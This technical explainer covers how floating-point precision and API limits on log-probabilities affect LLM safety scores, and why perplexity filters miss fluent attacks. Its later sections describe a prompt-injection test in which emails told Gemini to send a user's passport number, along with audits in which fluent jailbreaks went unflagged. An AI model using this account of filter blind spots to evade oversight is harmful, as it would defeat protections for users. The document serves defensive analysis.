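Raising a token's logit by one step of 0.125 multiplies its odds by exp(0.125), or about 1.13. With two candidates, this raises the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.531 if they start even, but only from 0.99995 to 0.99996 if the token's logit is already 10 higher. Rounding moves each logit by at most half a step, so it can change the difference between two logits by at most one step.

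These steps appear in an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a model running in BF16 reached the same point in an answer under two hardware settings. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. The ratio between them is 1.133, which corresponds to a logit gap of one 0.125 step. In the other run, the two probabilities were almost exactly equal at about 46.65 percent, which corresponds to tied logits. In both runs, the logit gaps between the top token and the other three candidates listed are also multiples of 0.125, to within 0.005.

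Rounding the logits and rounding 1 + r are therefore separate errors. A tool with BF16 logits can still compute useful log-odds for a probability of 0.999999, with an error of up to 0.125 on a value near 14. But a tool that adds the exponentials in BF16 rounds that probability to exactly 1, even if its logits are exact.

### Variation between runs

The rounding error in a sum depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. That order can change with the type and number of GPUs and with the batch, the group of requests that a GPU processes together. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is large enough to raise the total to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first, and then 0.0027, leaves the total at 1 because each small number is rounded away. In FP32 both orders give the same result.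 If these were the terms of a softmax, the top token's log-probability would be −0.0078 in one order and 0 in the other.

The same thing happens in the many sums throughout a model that produce its logits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so it should give the same text every time. For one reasoning model, the outputs differed on more than 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems in BF16, but on 2.2 percent in FP32. Its accuracy on AIME problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings in BF16 and zero in FP32. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

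They also measured the top token's probability at positions where all runs had produced the same text up to that point. This probability varied most in BF16, much less in FP16, and almost not at all in FP32.

Changing only the number format can change a model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models running in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit, but 49 to 100 percent of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and the task. For a 3-billion-parameter model, 19 percent of mathematics answers changed between right and wrong, while overall accuracy moved by one point.

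Nearly all of these changes began where the top two logits were almost equal. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced different outputs for 59 of 100 prompts. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the first differing token. The top logit's average lead at the first differing token was 0.039, compared with 5.7 at the positions Du and colleagues examined in the outputs that agreed. Errors from the model's earlier layers were about as large in both groups. A near-certain token therefore almost never changes, even though its logits contain about as much noise as any others.

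That noise was typically about 0.026 per logit, averaged over the whole vocabulary. If the errors of two logits are independent, their difference has an error of about 0.037, or nearly 4 percent in the odds. The noise in the top two tokens' logits may differ from the average, so 0.037 is only a rough estimate of the noise in a log-odds score.

Du and colleagues propose a repair that is useful for stable text but not for safety scores. It recalculates the output layer, the last step before the logits, in FP32 whenever the top two logits are less than 0.001 apart. This raised agreement on the TinyLlama mathematics prompts from 41 to 63 percent and added less than 4 percent to the running time. The gap is much larger for a confident verdict, so the repair would not apply. A tool that reads "yes" and "no" would have to recalculate those two logits in FP32 whatever the gap between them. That would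 remove the output layer's rounding error but not the errors from earlier layers.

Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 is more thorough, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They therefore store the weights in 16 bits and convert each one to FP32 just before use. With this method, fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs differed between settings, and memory use was 34 percent lower than with FP32 throughout.

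### Why the noise seems to vanish near certainty

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei processors, putting each test question into batches with randomly chosen other questions. They compared the probabilities of the same tokens across runs, up to the first position where the texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The researchers infer that rounding affects a model less if more of its token probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

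The inference holds for the text a model writes, but not for a tool that reads log-odds. If noise changes the log-odds by a small amount δ, then to a close approximation

change in p = p(1 − p)δ, and change in log p = (1 − p)δ.

Both shrink towards zero as p approaches one, even if δ stays the same. The formula implies that probabilities of 0.5 should vary 2.8 times as much as probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9. Fu and colleagues found that the variation was largely independent of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so constant noise in log-odds is an approximation.

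In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning in which one program generates a model's answers and another calculates the training updates, and the two produce slightly different logits. They show that if no logit differs by more than ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most 2ε(1 − p). Raising the token's own logit changes its log-probability at the rate 1 − p, and raising all the other tokens' logits together changes it at the rate −(1 − p). In the worst case the two effects add up, which gives the factor of 2.

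The limit is exact only for very small errors. For larger errors, the factor 2ε becomes exp(2ε) − 1. With BF16 logits between 16 and 32, ε is 0.0625, so the log-probability can change by at most about 0.13(1 − p). The limit for log-odds is 2ε, or 0.125, and does not shrink as p approaches one.

### Disagreement between serving systems

Open models run on programs called inference engines, which arrange the same calculations in different ways. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared two common engines, vLLM and SGLang. Both ran the same Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters in BF16 and chose each token from the 20 most likely. Each engine generated 512 texts of 500 tokens for each prompt. The researchers then ran every text through both engines and recorded the log-probability each engine assigned to each token.

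They looked closely at two prompts, one asking for a story and one for code. The engines' log-probabilities differed more on the story, with a standard deviation of 0.051 compared with 0.040. The tokens of the code also had a higher average probability, 0.70 compared with 0.54. When Price and colleagues grouped the tokens by probability, both prompts followed the same curve:

standard deviation of the difference in log-probability ≈ 0.09(1 − p).

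Disagreement here means the spread of the differences between the engines for the same token after the same text, so a constant offset between them would not affect it. It does not measure how often the engines would choose different tokens. The curve leaves out tokens that only one engine ranked in its top 20. Price and colleagues call the result suggestive because it rests on two prompts and one small model.

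Dividing the curve by 1 − p converts it to log-odds and gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 at every level of confidence. The table shows all three scales, with values calculated from the fitted curve. The last row extrapolates the curve to a level of confidence so extreme that two prompts are hardly enough to test it.

| Probability p | Noise in p | Noise in log-probability | Noise in log-odds |
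|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00000009 | 0.00000009 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the noise in the log-probability is smaller than the gap between neighboring FP32 results, so two engines could report the same log-probability even though their odds differ by 9 percent. If both engines report zero, that is even weaker evidence that they agree.

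Repeating a query on one engine does not show how much its probabilities differ from another engine's. When Price and colleagues scored the texts repeatedly in the same batches that had produced them, each engine's probabilities varied by about 0.03 percent. In batches of 256, vLLM's varied by 1.9 percent, while SGLang's did not vary. Some attention programs, which carry out one of the model's main operations, gave identical results for a request on its own and varied only when other users' requests shared the batch. A developer who tests a tool on an idle machine can therefore underestimate the noise in service.

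The probabilities also depend on how a text is scored. Both engines have a function that scores a finished text in one call, but it does the calculations differently from the way the engine does them when writing. In 37 percent of the texts that SGLang had written, this function gave at least one token a probability of zero because the token was no longer in the top 20. This happened in 0.6 percent of vLLM's texts, and in none from either engine when the researchers replayed them token by token. The scoring function gave nearly the same result every time, so averaging repeated calls would not have exposed the error. A threshold chosen with one scoring method may not suit the other.

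### Effects on the scores that tools use

The two kinds of error harm different scores. The table shows the calculated effects. Its last column assumes BF16 logits between 16 and 32, with exact arithmetic afterwards.

| Score | Effect of rounding 1 + r to 1 | Effect of coarse logits |
|---|---|---|
| Top token's log-probability | Exactly 0 | At most about 0.13(1 − p) |
| Perplexity | Tiny in FP32, but very predictable texts can tie | Small, and mostly from uncertain tokens |
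| Entropy over all tokens | Loses up to 6 percent in FP32 | Up to about 13 percent of a very small value |
| Log-odds from a rounded probability | Infinite | Up to 0.125 while p is below 1 |
| Log-odds from logits | None | Up to 0.125 |
| Difference between two log-probabilities | Almost none | Up to 0.125 |
| Choice of the most likely token | None | Can change if the lead is below 0.125 |

Rounding removes little of the entropy because most of it comes from the rival tokens. If the only rival has a probability of 10⁻⁹, it contributes about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ to the entropy, while the top token contributes only 10⁻⁹, which is the part that rounding removes. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" also survives rounding, because both contain the same −log(1 + r), which cancels even if the computer has rounded it.

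How much rounding affects perplexity depends on the number format. In FP32, the error in each token's log-probability is at most 0.00000006, which is too small to matter for any threshold. If a tool adds the exponentials in BF16, the error can reach 0.004 per token, or nearly 2 over a text of 500 tokens. Texts whose tokens all have probabilities above 0.996 then get a perplexity of exactly 1, even if their true perplexities differ.

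None of these experiments measured the AUROC of a safety tool, but a calculation gives a rough idea of how much computer arithmetic could lower it. Suppose a verdict score has normally distributed log-odds, with a mean of 8 for negative cases, a mean of 10.4 for positive cases, and a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Log-odds of 8 already correspond to a probability of 0.9997. With exact log-odds, the AUROC is 0.80.

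Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.09, matching the noise between the two engines, lowers the AUROC by only about 0.0002. Plain log-probabilities in FP32 also keep the AUROC at 0.80, because very few cases reach a lead of 16.6. If the tool sums the exponentials in BF16, 89 percent of the negative cases and 99 percent of the positive ones get a log-probability of exactly 0, and the AUROC falls to 0.55.

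Noise matters more when a probability is close to a fixed threshold. If a tool releases answers with a probability above 0.99, a change of 0.09 in the log-odds can reverse the decision for answers between about 0.989 and 0.991. Larger changes also occur more often than they would under a normal distribution. In repeated queries to the small Qwen3 model, Price and colleagues found that the variance at the noisiest 1 percent of positions was at least 12 times the average, so the standard deviation there was at least about three and a half times the typical one.

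## What do commercial interfaces return, and what do they leave out?

Commercial interfaces that provide log-probabilities return one for each token the model wrote and, on request, those of the most likely tokens at that position, up to 20. They leave out the logits and the log-probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. Most of the newest commercial models return no log-probabilities. When a model is extremely confident, the chosen token's log-probability can round to zero, but the other values in the list may still contain the information lost to rounding.

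### What a response contains

For each token of an answer, OpenAI's chat interface returns the token, its log-probability and a list of likely tokens with their log-probabilities. A full list has 20 tokens and usually includes the chosen one, which leaves 19 alternatives. The interface returns no log-probabilities for text the model did not write, so a perplexity filter cannot use it to score an incoming prompt, and a membership test cannot use it to score a suspected training example.

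According to the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, the list of most likely tokens is in rare cases shorter than the developer requested. If the chosen token is not among the 20 most likely, the interface returns −9999.0 in place of its log-probability.

Commercial interfaces return some answers without log-probabilities. A developer in the forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* reported that OpenAI turns them off in some cases, such as when the model calls a function to operate other software. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for labels got an empty list from both models after requiring answers in a fixed data format. A monitor may therefore have no data for the steps in which a model takes an action or gives a machine-readable verdict.

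### The −9999.0 marker

Read literally, a log-probability of −9999 is a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³, far too small for a standard 64-bit number. It is a marker, and a program that averages it with real values gets a meaningless result. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one marker adds

9999 / 1000 ≈ 10

to the average negative log-probability, which multiplies the perplexity by exp(9.999), or about 22,000. An answer with a true perplexity of 1.1 then appears to have one of about 24,000. In an answer of 14 tokens or fewer, the perplexity exceeds the largest 64-bit number and comes out as infinity.

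The other values in the record put an upper limit on the token's probability. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a March 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted 20 values for each token of a short poem. After "Whispers of forgotten dreams", the model wrote "are", and the API returned the marker for that token. The 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 94.5 percent. The least likely of them has a log-probability of −5.77, so the probability of "are" was at most 0.31 percent.

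A tool can replace the marker with that lowest listed value and treat the resulting perplexity as a lower limit. In the 1,000-token answer, the replacement adds 0.006 to the average instead of 10.

If the model samples from its full distribution, it picks an unlisted token about one time in 18 at a position like this one. It almost never does so when one token has nearly all the probability, so very predictable text should contain hardly any markers. But another developer in the thread reported that GPT-4o had been returning markers since March 18 for brackets and colons in JSON, a data format with strict punctuation. The record this developer posted, for a quotation mark followed by a colon, also had an empty list of alternatives.

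Such punctuation is usually close to certain, so the marker probably stood for missing data there. A tool that includes the marker's value in an average would treat one of the most predictable tokens in the answer as the least likely. An empty list beside the marker suggests that data is missing, and the tool should then leave the token unscored.

### A token reported as certain

The same poem opens with "Beneath", which the model wrote as the tokens "B", "ene" and "ath". The table shows some of the log-probabilities the developer posted for the second and third tokens.

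| Place in the list | After "B" | After "Bene" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ene: −0.000021 | ath: 0.000000 |
| 2 | ough: −12.125021 | volent: −23.375000 |
| 3 | reeze: −12.375021 | end-of-text marker: −23.500000 |
| 4 | ubbles: −12.875021 | athe: −23.750000 |
| 20 | orne: −16.625021 | line break: −30.250000 |

After "Bene", the interface returns a probability of exactly 1 for "ath" and probabilities above zero for 19 other tokens. The developer complained that the total exceeds 100 percent, which it does by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This excess is so small that FP32 rounds the top token's log-probability to 0.

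The small terms survive in the list because the interface reports each one separately. Adding them up gives r, the combined probability of the listed rivals, and the log-odds follow from it:

r ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so log-odds ≈ −log r ≈ 22.3.

A tool that reads only the first value cannot distinguish this token from any other whose value rounds to zero. A tool that requests five values instead of 20 gets log-odds of 22.4, so a short list is enough here.

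This log-odds figure is an upper limit, because unlisted tokens also have some probability. None of them can be more likely than the line break in 20th place, so in a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the unlisted tokens could together add at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to r, which would lower the log-odds to 18.0. The true value is probably much closer to 22, since the last nine of the 19 listed alternatives together contribute less than 1 percent of r.

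The position after "B" provides a check, because the top token's log-probability did not round to zero there. That value gives log-odds of 10.77, while the 19 listed alternatives give 10.82. The unlisted tokens had roughly 5 percent of the probability of all tokens other than the top one, so leaving them out raised the log-odds by only 0.05.

In summer 2026, a user posted similar output from GPT-4.1 in *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*. The model rated something "good" with a log-probability of −0.00000115, and "bad" came second at −13.75. The log-odds of "good" are 13.68 when calculated from its own log-probability and 13.72 when calculated from the four listed alternatives.

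These examples are a few positions from outputs that users chose to post, and the log-odds are calculated from the numbers they posted. The examples show that the list can still contain the signal, but not whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Inferring the number format from 20 values

After "Bene", all the log-probabilities except the top token's are multiples of 0.125. After "B", they are multiples of 0.125 minus 0.000021. Output from the older GPT-3.5 in the GPT-4.1 thread doesn't show this pattern. Ordinary softmax arithmetic can produce it, although some forum users concluded that OpenAI was altering the numbers.

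Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, use this pattern to infer the number format of a hidden model's logits. Every log-probability at a position is a logit minus the same constant:

log-probability of token i = z_i − w,

where w is the log-sum-exp of all the logits. If the logits are in BF16, each z_i must be one of the 65,536 numbers that BF16 can represent. Subtracting w, which the software computes in FP32, hides this, but adding the right w back reveals it.

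In one of their examples, the first two log-probabilities are −1.012399 and −2.371774. Adding 3.137399 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, both of which are exact BF16 numbers. To find this constant, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that the first logit is one of the numbers the format can represent. Each possibility implies a value of w, so BF16 allows at most 65,536 values.
2. Add each candidate w to the other 19 log-probabilities, and discard it if any result is more than 0.00001 from a number in the format.
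3. If a candidate survives, report that format. Otherwise, try the next finer format, starting with 8-bit ones and ending with FP32 if nothing else fits.

The tolerance in the second step allows for FP32 rounding. Without it, the method would have rejected the correct constant in the same example because one recovered logit was off by about 0.0000002.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a small open model whose logits they had rounded to known formats, using 100 prompts with 20 log-probabilities each. The method misidentified one 8-bit format as another in 11 percent of cases, because a different constant can sometimes make the same values fit a coarser format. They then sent 100 simple prompts, such as requests to add two numbers, to each of ten commercial models.

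| Inferred format of the logits | Models | Prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, both Gemini 2.0 models (Flash and Flash-Lite) | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones. Twenty values are very unlikely to fit the BF16 numbers by chance, whereas the method defaults to FP32 when no other format fits. A provider that stores logits in BF16 but rescales them in FP32 before softmax would also appear to use FP32, as would one with a nonstandard format. The method identifies only the format of the logits that enter softmax, and a model may use other formats elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm any of the commercial results, and note that a provider could defeat the method by adding random noise.

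If the test indicates that the logits are in BF16, a safety tool that relies on them will have coarse log-odds. Repeating the test could also alert an operator that the provider has switched to a coarser format and that a threshold needs checking. It would not detect changes inside the model that leave the logit format unchanged.

### What the top-20 cap hides

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports how much probability the top of the list covers in 12 open models. The paper develops a detector for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) that reads the 20 log-probabilities at each token of an answer as a time series. The table also gives the detector's macro-F1 score with lists of different lengths from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

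| Length of list | Share of probability covered, by model | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Twenty values cover nearly all the probability, and the improvement from 10 to 20 is small. If the top token has a probability of 0.999999, the list covers at least that much.

Log-odds can be inaccurate even when coverage is high, because they depend on the rivals' probability alone. Suppose the top token leaves a probability of one in a million, spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens. The 19 listed rivals then have only 0.02 percent of that remainder, and the log-odds calculated from them are 22.4 instead of 13.8. A tool can avoid this error by using the top token's own log-probability and adding up the alternatives only when rounding has made that value zero or nearly zero.

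Lower-ranked alternatives in the list can still be useful to a detector. The log-probabilities of the 15th and 17th alternatives were among the ten most influential inputs to Shapiro and colleagues' detector. Adding the entropy of the alternatives, calculated without the chosen token, raised the detector's score by about 3 points out of 100. That entropy depends only on how the alternatives' probabilities compare with one another, so it does not have to approach zero when the chosen token's probability approaches 1.

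Studies differ in how they treat unlisted tokens. Shapiro and colleagues divide the 20 probabilities by their sum before calculating entropy, which sets every other token's probability to zero. Granite Guardian's verdict score also gives no weight to variants of "yes" or "no" that are missing from its list. Toney-Wails and Wails assign the missing probability to a single "other" token. This method is more accurate for uncertain positions, but it can fail near certainty. After "Bene" in the poem, the listed probabilities add up to slightly more than one, which leaves −2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the "other" token. A negative number has no real logarithm, so a program has to set this value to zero.

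A longer list would not always include the tokens a tool needs. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested 200 log-probabilities per position (ten times the usual commercial limit) from five small open models and checked how often the list included every valid answer letter.

| Test | Examples with every letter among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 99.3% |
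| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 89.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, mostly four options) | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 78.6% |

A list of 20 from the same models could do no better, though Karmakar and Chatterjee did not measure how much worse it would be, if at all. The missing letters had little effect on their results because the letters they found accounted for more than 96 percent of the total probability of all valid letters on every test.

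Their confidence score divides the chosen letter's probability by the total for the letters in the list, so a missing letter counts as zero. This can make a model look certain when it is not. For example, if a model is about to write "The answer is" and gives the letter A a probability of 0.001, A still gets a confidence of exactly 1 when no other letter is in the list. Dividing by the total could change a result greatly even with 200 values. For one model and prompt on the film reviews, it lowered the calibration error from 0.891 to 0.066.

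If a token is missing from a full list of top tokens, its log-probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed. A tool that compares "yes" with "no" can therefore calculate a minimum difference between them when only one is listed. Setting the missing token's probability to zero would make the difference infinite.

### Who still returns log-probabilities

By late 2026, developers who needed log-probabilities from a commercial model usually had to choose an older model or turn reasoning off. The table separates what providers have documented from what users have found by trying the interfaces.

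| Models | Log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not with reasoning on; apparently allowed with it off | OpenAI's documents |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Partly, with reasoning off | User tests, March 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Output posted by users |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Forum reply, August 2026 |
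| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User report, August 2026 |
| Anthropic's frontier models | No | Zhang and colleagues |
| Open-weight models | Yes, from some hosts or on one's own hardware | Host's documents |

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3 without log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove them from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so neither can return log-probabilities. The other three models can run with reasoning off, and the instruction implies that log-probabilities are then available, but the guide does not confirm this, and it does not cover the GPT-6.2 models.

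A post in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The developer who started the thread had used log-probabilities as a confidence score for answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

The models in between behaved inconsistently. In March 2026, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned lists of up to five tokens. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave a server error when the user requested a list of two or more tokens. Another user later got a list of 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Without a list, a tool cannot recover the log-odds of a token whose log-probability has rounded to zero.

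GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still appear in OpenAI's model list. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 values works with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's newer Decisions service, which became generally available with GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, returns answers of a fixed type. The medical benchmark described earlier used probabilities from GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These probabilities are an alternative to log-probabilities for multiple-choice verdicts but can't replace token-by-token scores for a longer text.

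Google expanded access to log-probabilities and then withdrew it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun rejecting requests that had worked until that day. A second user briefly reported the same problem with Gemini 2.5.

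In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether the lack of log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reply does not cover later generations.

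Access to an older Gemini model may not be enough for a monitor that runs all day. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reached a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. Google's newer Interactions interface also has no settings for log-probabilities, according to a developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

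Zhang and colleagues report that, when they wrote, none of the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic returned log-probabilities. They attribute this to security concerns, since the values can reveal details of a proprietary model.

Hosts of open-weight models have less to protect, because anyone can download the weights. Together AI's *Log probabilities* shows how to request log-probabilities from Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. In its example, the model answers a question about New York and gives " York" a log-probability of −0.000002026558 after "New".

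That number is 17 times the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number, which suggests that the host's software added the exponentials in FP32. If so, the value could be off by half a gap, or about 3 percent, and the log-odds of 13.1 by about 0.03. The log-probability of "New", −0.39648438, matches a BF16 number to every digit shown, so the software may have rounded its results to 16 bits. Rounding at that stage causes little error when the model is nearly certain.

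An operator whose provider returns no log-probabilities can run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's values. Shapiro and colleagues tested their detector this way on answers from many sources, using vLLM, which returns the actual log-probability of each token in the text, however low its rank. About 2 percent of the tokens were outside the top 19, so an interface that reported −9999.0 for them would have raised the average negative log-probability by about 200.

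The scores from this method measure how predictable the answer is to the open model, which may differ from the confidence of the model that wrote it. They also depend on which open model does the scoring. The performance of the detector trained on Llama's values fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it received values from a Qwen model, so an operator who changes the scoring model has to retrain the detector.

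## What does a perplexity filter miss when the text is easy to predict?

A perplexity filter misses harmful text that its scoring model predicts easily, such as attacks written in fluent prose, because only surprising tokens can raise its score. A short stretch of gibberish can also pass if the filter averages it with a long, predictable text. Similarly, monitors that track a model's log-probabilities as it generates text may raise no alarm when the model repeats itself with high confidence. More precise arithmetic would not fix these failures, because they come from what the tools measure.

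### The procedure and the threshold

A perplexity filter runs incoming text through a scoring model and flags it if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A windowed filter splits the text into short blocks and flags the whole text if any block's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English. All of those requests therefore pass the filter, and other defences have to deal with them.

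For *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind chose the threshold that flagged 1 percent of a set of harmless texts. The NeMo Guardrails filter described in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* uses a fixed perplexity threshold of 1845.65. It scores the beginning and the end of a prompt with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019.

A perplexity threshold suits only one scoring model, since a stronger model assigns the same text lower perplexity. The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. Google's researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, so a threshold that works for email may cause many false alarms on them.

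### How predictable text hides a surprising passage

Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a negative log-probability of 0.1 nats (natural-log units) each and 20 odd tokens with 6 nats each. The total is 18 + 120 = 138 nats, so the average over 200 tokens is 0.69 and the perplexity, exp(0.69), is about 2. The table shows how the result depends on which tokens the filter averages.

| Tokens averaged | Average in nats | Perplexity |
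|---|---|---|
| The 180 ordinary tokens | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The whole prompt of 200 tokens | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| The same 20 odd tokens in a prompt of 2,000 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| A ten-token window, half of it odd | 3.05 | 21 |
| A ten-token window of odd tokens only | 6 | 403 |

A perplexity of 2 is unremarkable because many harmless prompts score far higher. The window inside the odd passage scores about 400, however long the rest of the prompt is. But if an odd passage is shorter than two windows, the block boundaries may split it and lower the score, as the fourth row shows.

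A perplexity filter that checks a prompt window by window is more likely to wrongly flag a long harmless prompt than a short one. If each harmless window has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter flags about 1 percent of harmless prompts with 10 windows and 18 percent of those with 200.

The best window size varies by study and model. Jain and colleagues got the best average results with 10 tokens, and Google's researchers got theirs with 20. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) found that the best size ranged from 1 to 15 tokens across six open models. In those tests, 20-token windows did consistently worse because they mixed the attack with more of the harmless text around it.

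### Why the filter cannot simply work in both directions

Scoring text in windows helps only if some part of the text is surprising. If the text is predictable throughout, every window has a perplexity near the minimum of 1, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough to flag it would also flag almost all other text.

A filter that instead flagged unusually low perplexity would also catch legitimate text, since much of it is predictable. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity for finding harmful documents planted among genuine ones. On financial documents the AUROC was 0.197, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the planted texts were more predictable than the genuine ones. Reversing the filter would have penalized the most reliable genuine passages. It would also have done worse than guessing on the two other document sets, where the original filter's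 AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760.

One rule in NVIDIA's software does react to predictable text. The function reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, describes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is too high. Halving the perplexity therefore halves the length at which the rule flags a prompt. When the perplexity is close to 1, the rule is just a limit on length, and it cannot distinguish a long harmful prompt from an equally long and predictable harmless one.

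### Results on gibberish and on fluent attacks

Early results looked good because the attacks of the time were easy to recognize. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested their filters with five chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The whole-prompt filter caught all the gibberish attacks for four models and 99 percent for the fifth, and the windowed filter caught all of them for every model.

On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9 percent. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 percent across models. Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of refusing them.

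In another test, the attacker aimed for low perplexity. The optimizers could not make prompts both predictable and effective. By the time most attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, they worked about as well as a request with no attack added. That was a limit of the optimizers available in 2023, and later attacks overcame it.

In tests reported in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers hid instructions in emails that a Gemini model would read, telling it to send the user's passport number to the attacker. With the threshold set at 1 percent false alarms, a perplexity filter detected 75 percent of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69 percent of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the natural-language attacks on either model.

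With the filter in place on Gemini 2.0, the most successful natural-language attack worked 99.8 percent of the time, and the best gibberish attack worked 97.8 percent of the time. The two experiments used different models and measures, which may explain why the gibberish result seems to conflict with the detection rates for Gemini 1.5. The Gemini 1.5 figures are the share of attack texts the filter detected, while the Gemini 2.0 figures are success rates for the single text that did best against the filtered model. An attacker can reuse one text that passes, so a filter that detects most attack texts may still stop few actual attacks.

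In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences that inspect or alter a model's input. They collected 100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model produce content it should refuse) from more than 40 public sources, all written in ordinary fluent language. They ran each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and tried five thresholds for the perplexity filter, for a total of 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of these records, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

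The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so they provide weaker evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would. If the 100 prompts were a random sample, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 3.7 percent, using the 95 percent interval that the audit uses for other results. With 3,000 independent prompts, the limit would be 0.13 percent. At either limit, the filter is of little use against this kind of attack.

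Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold would help, because the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range for harmless prompts. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often the filter flags harmless prompts.

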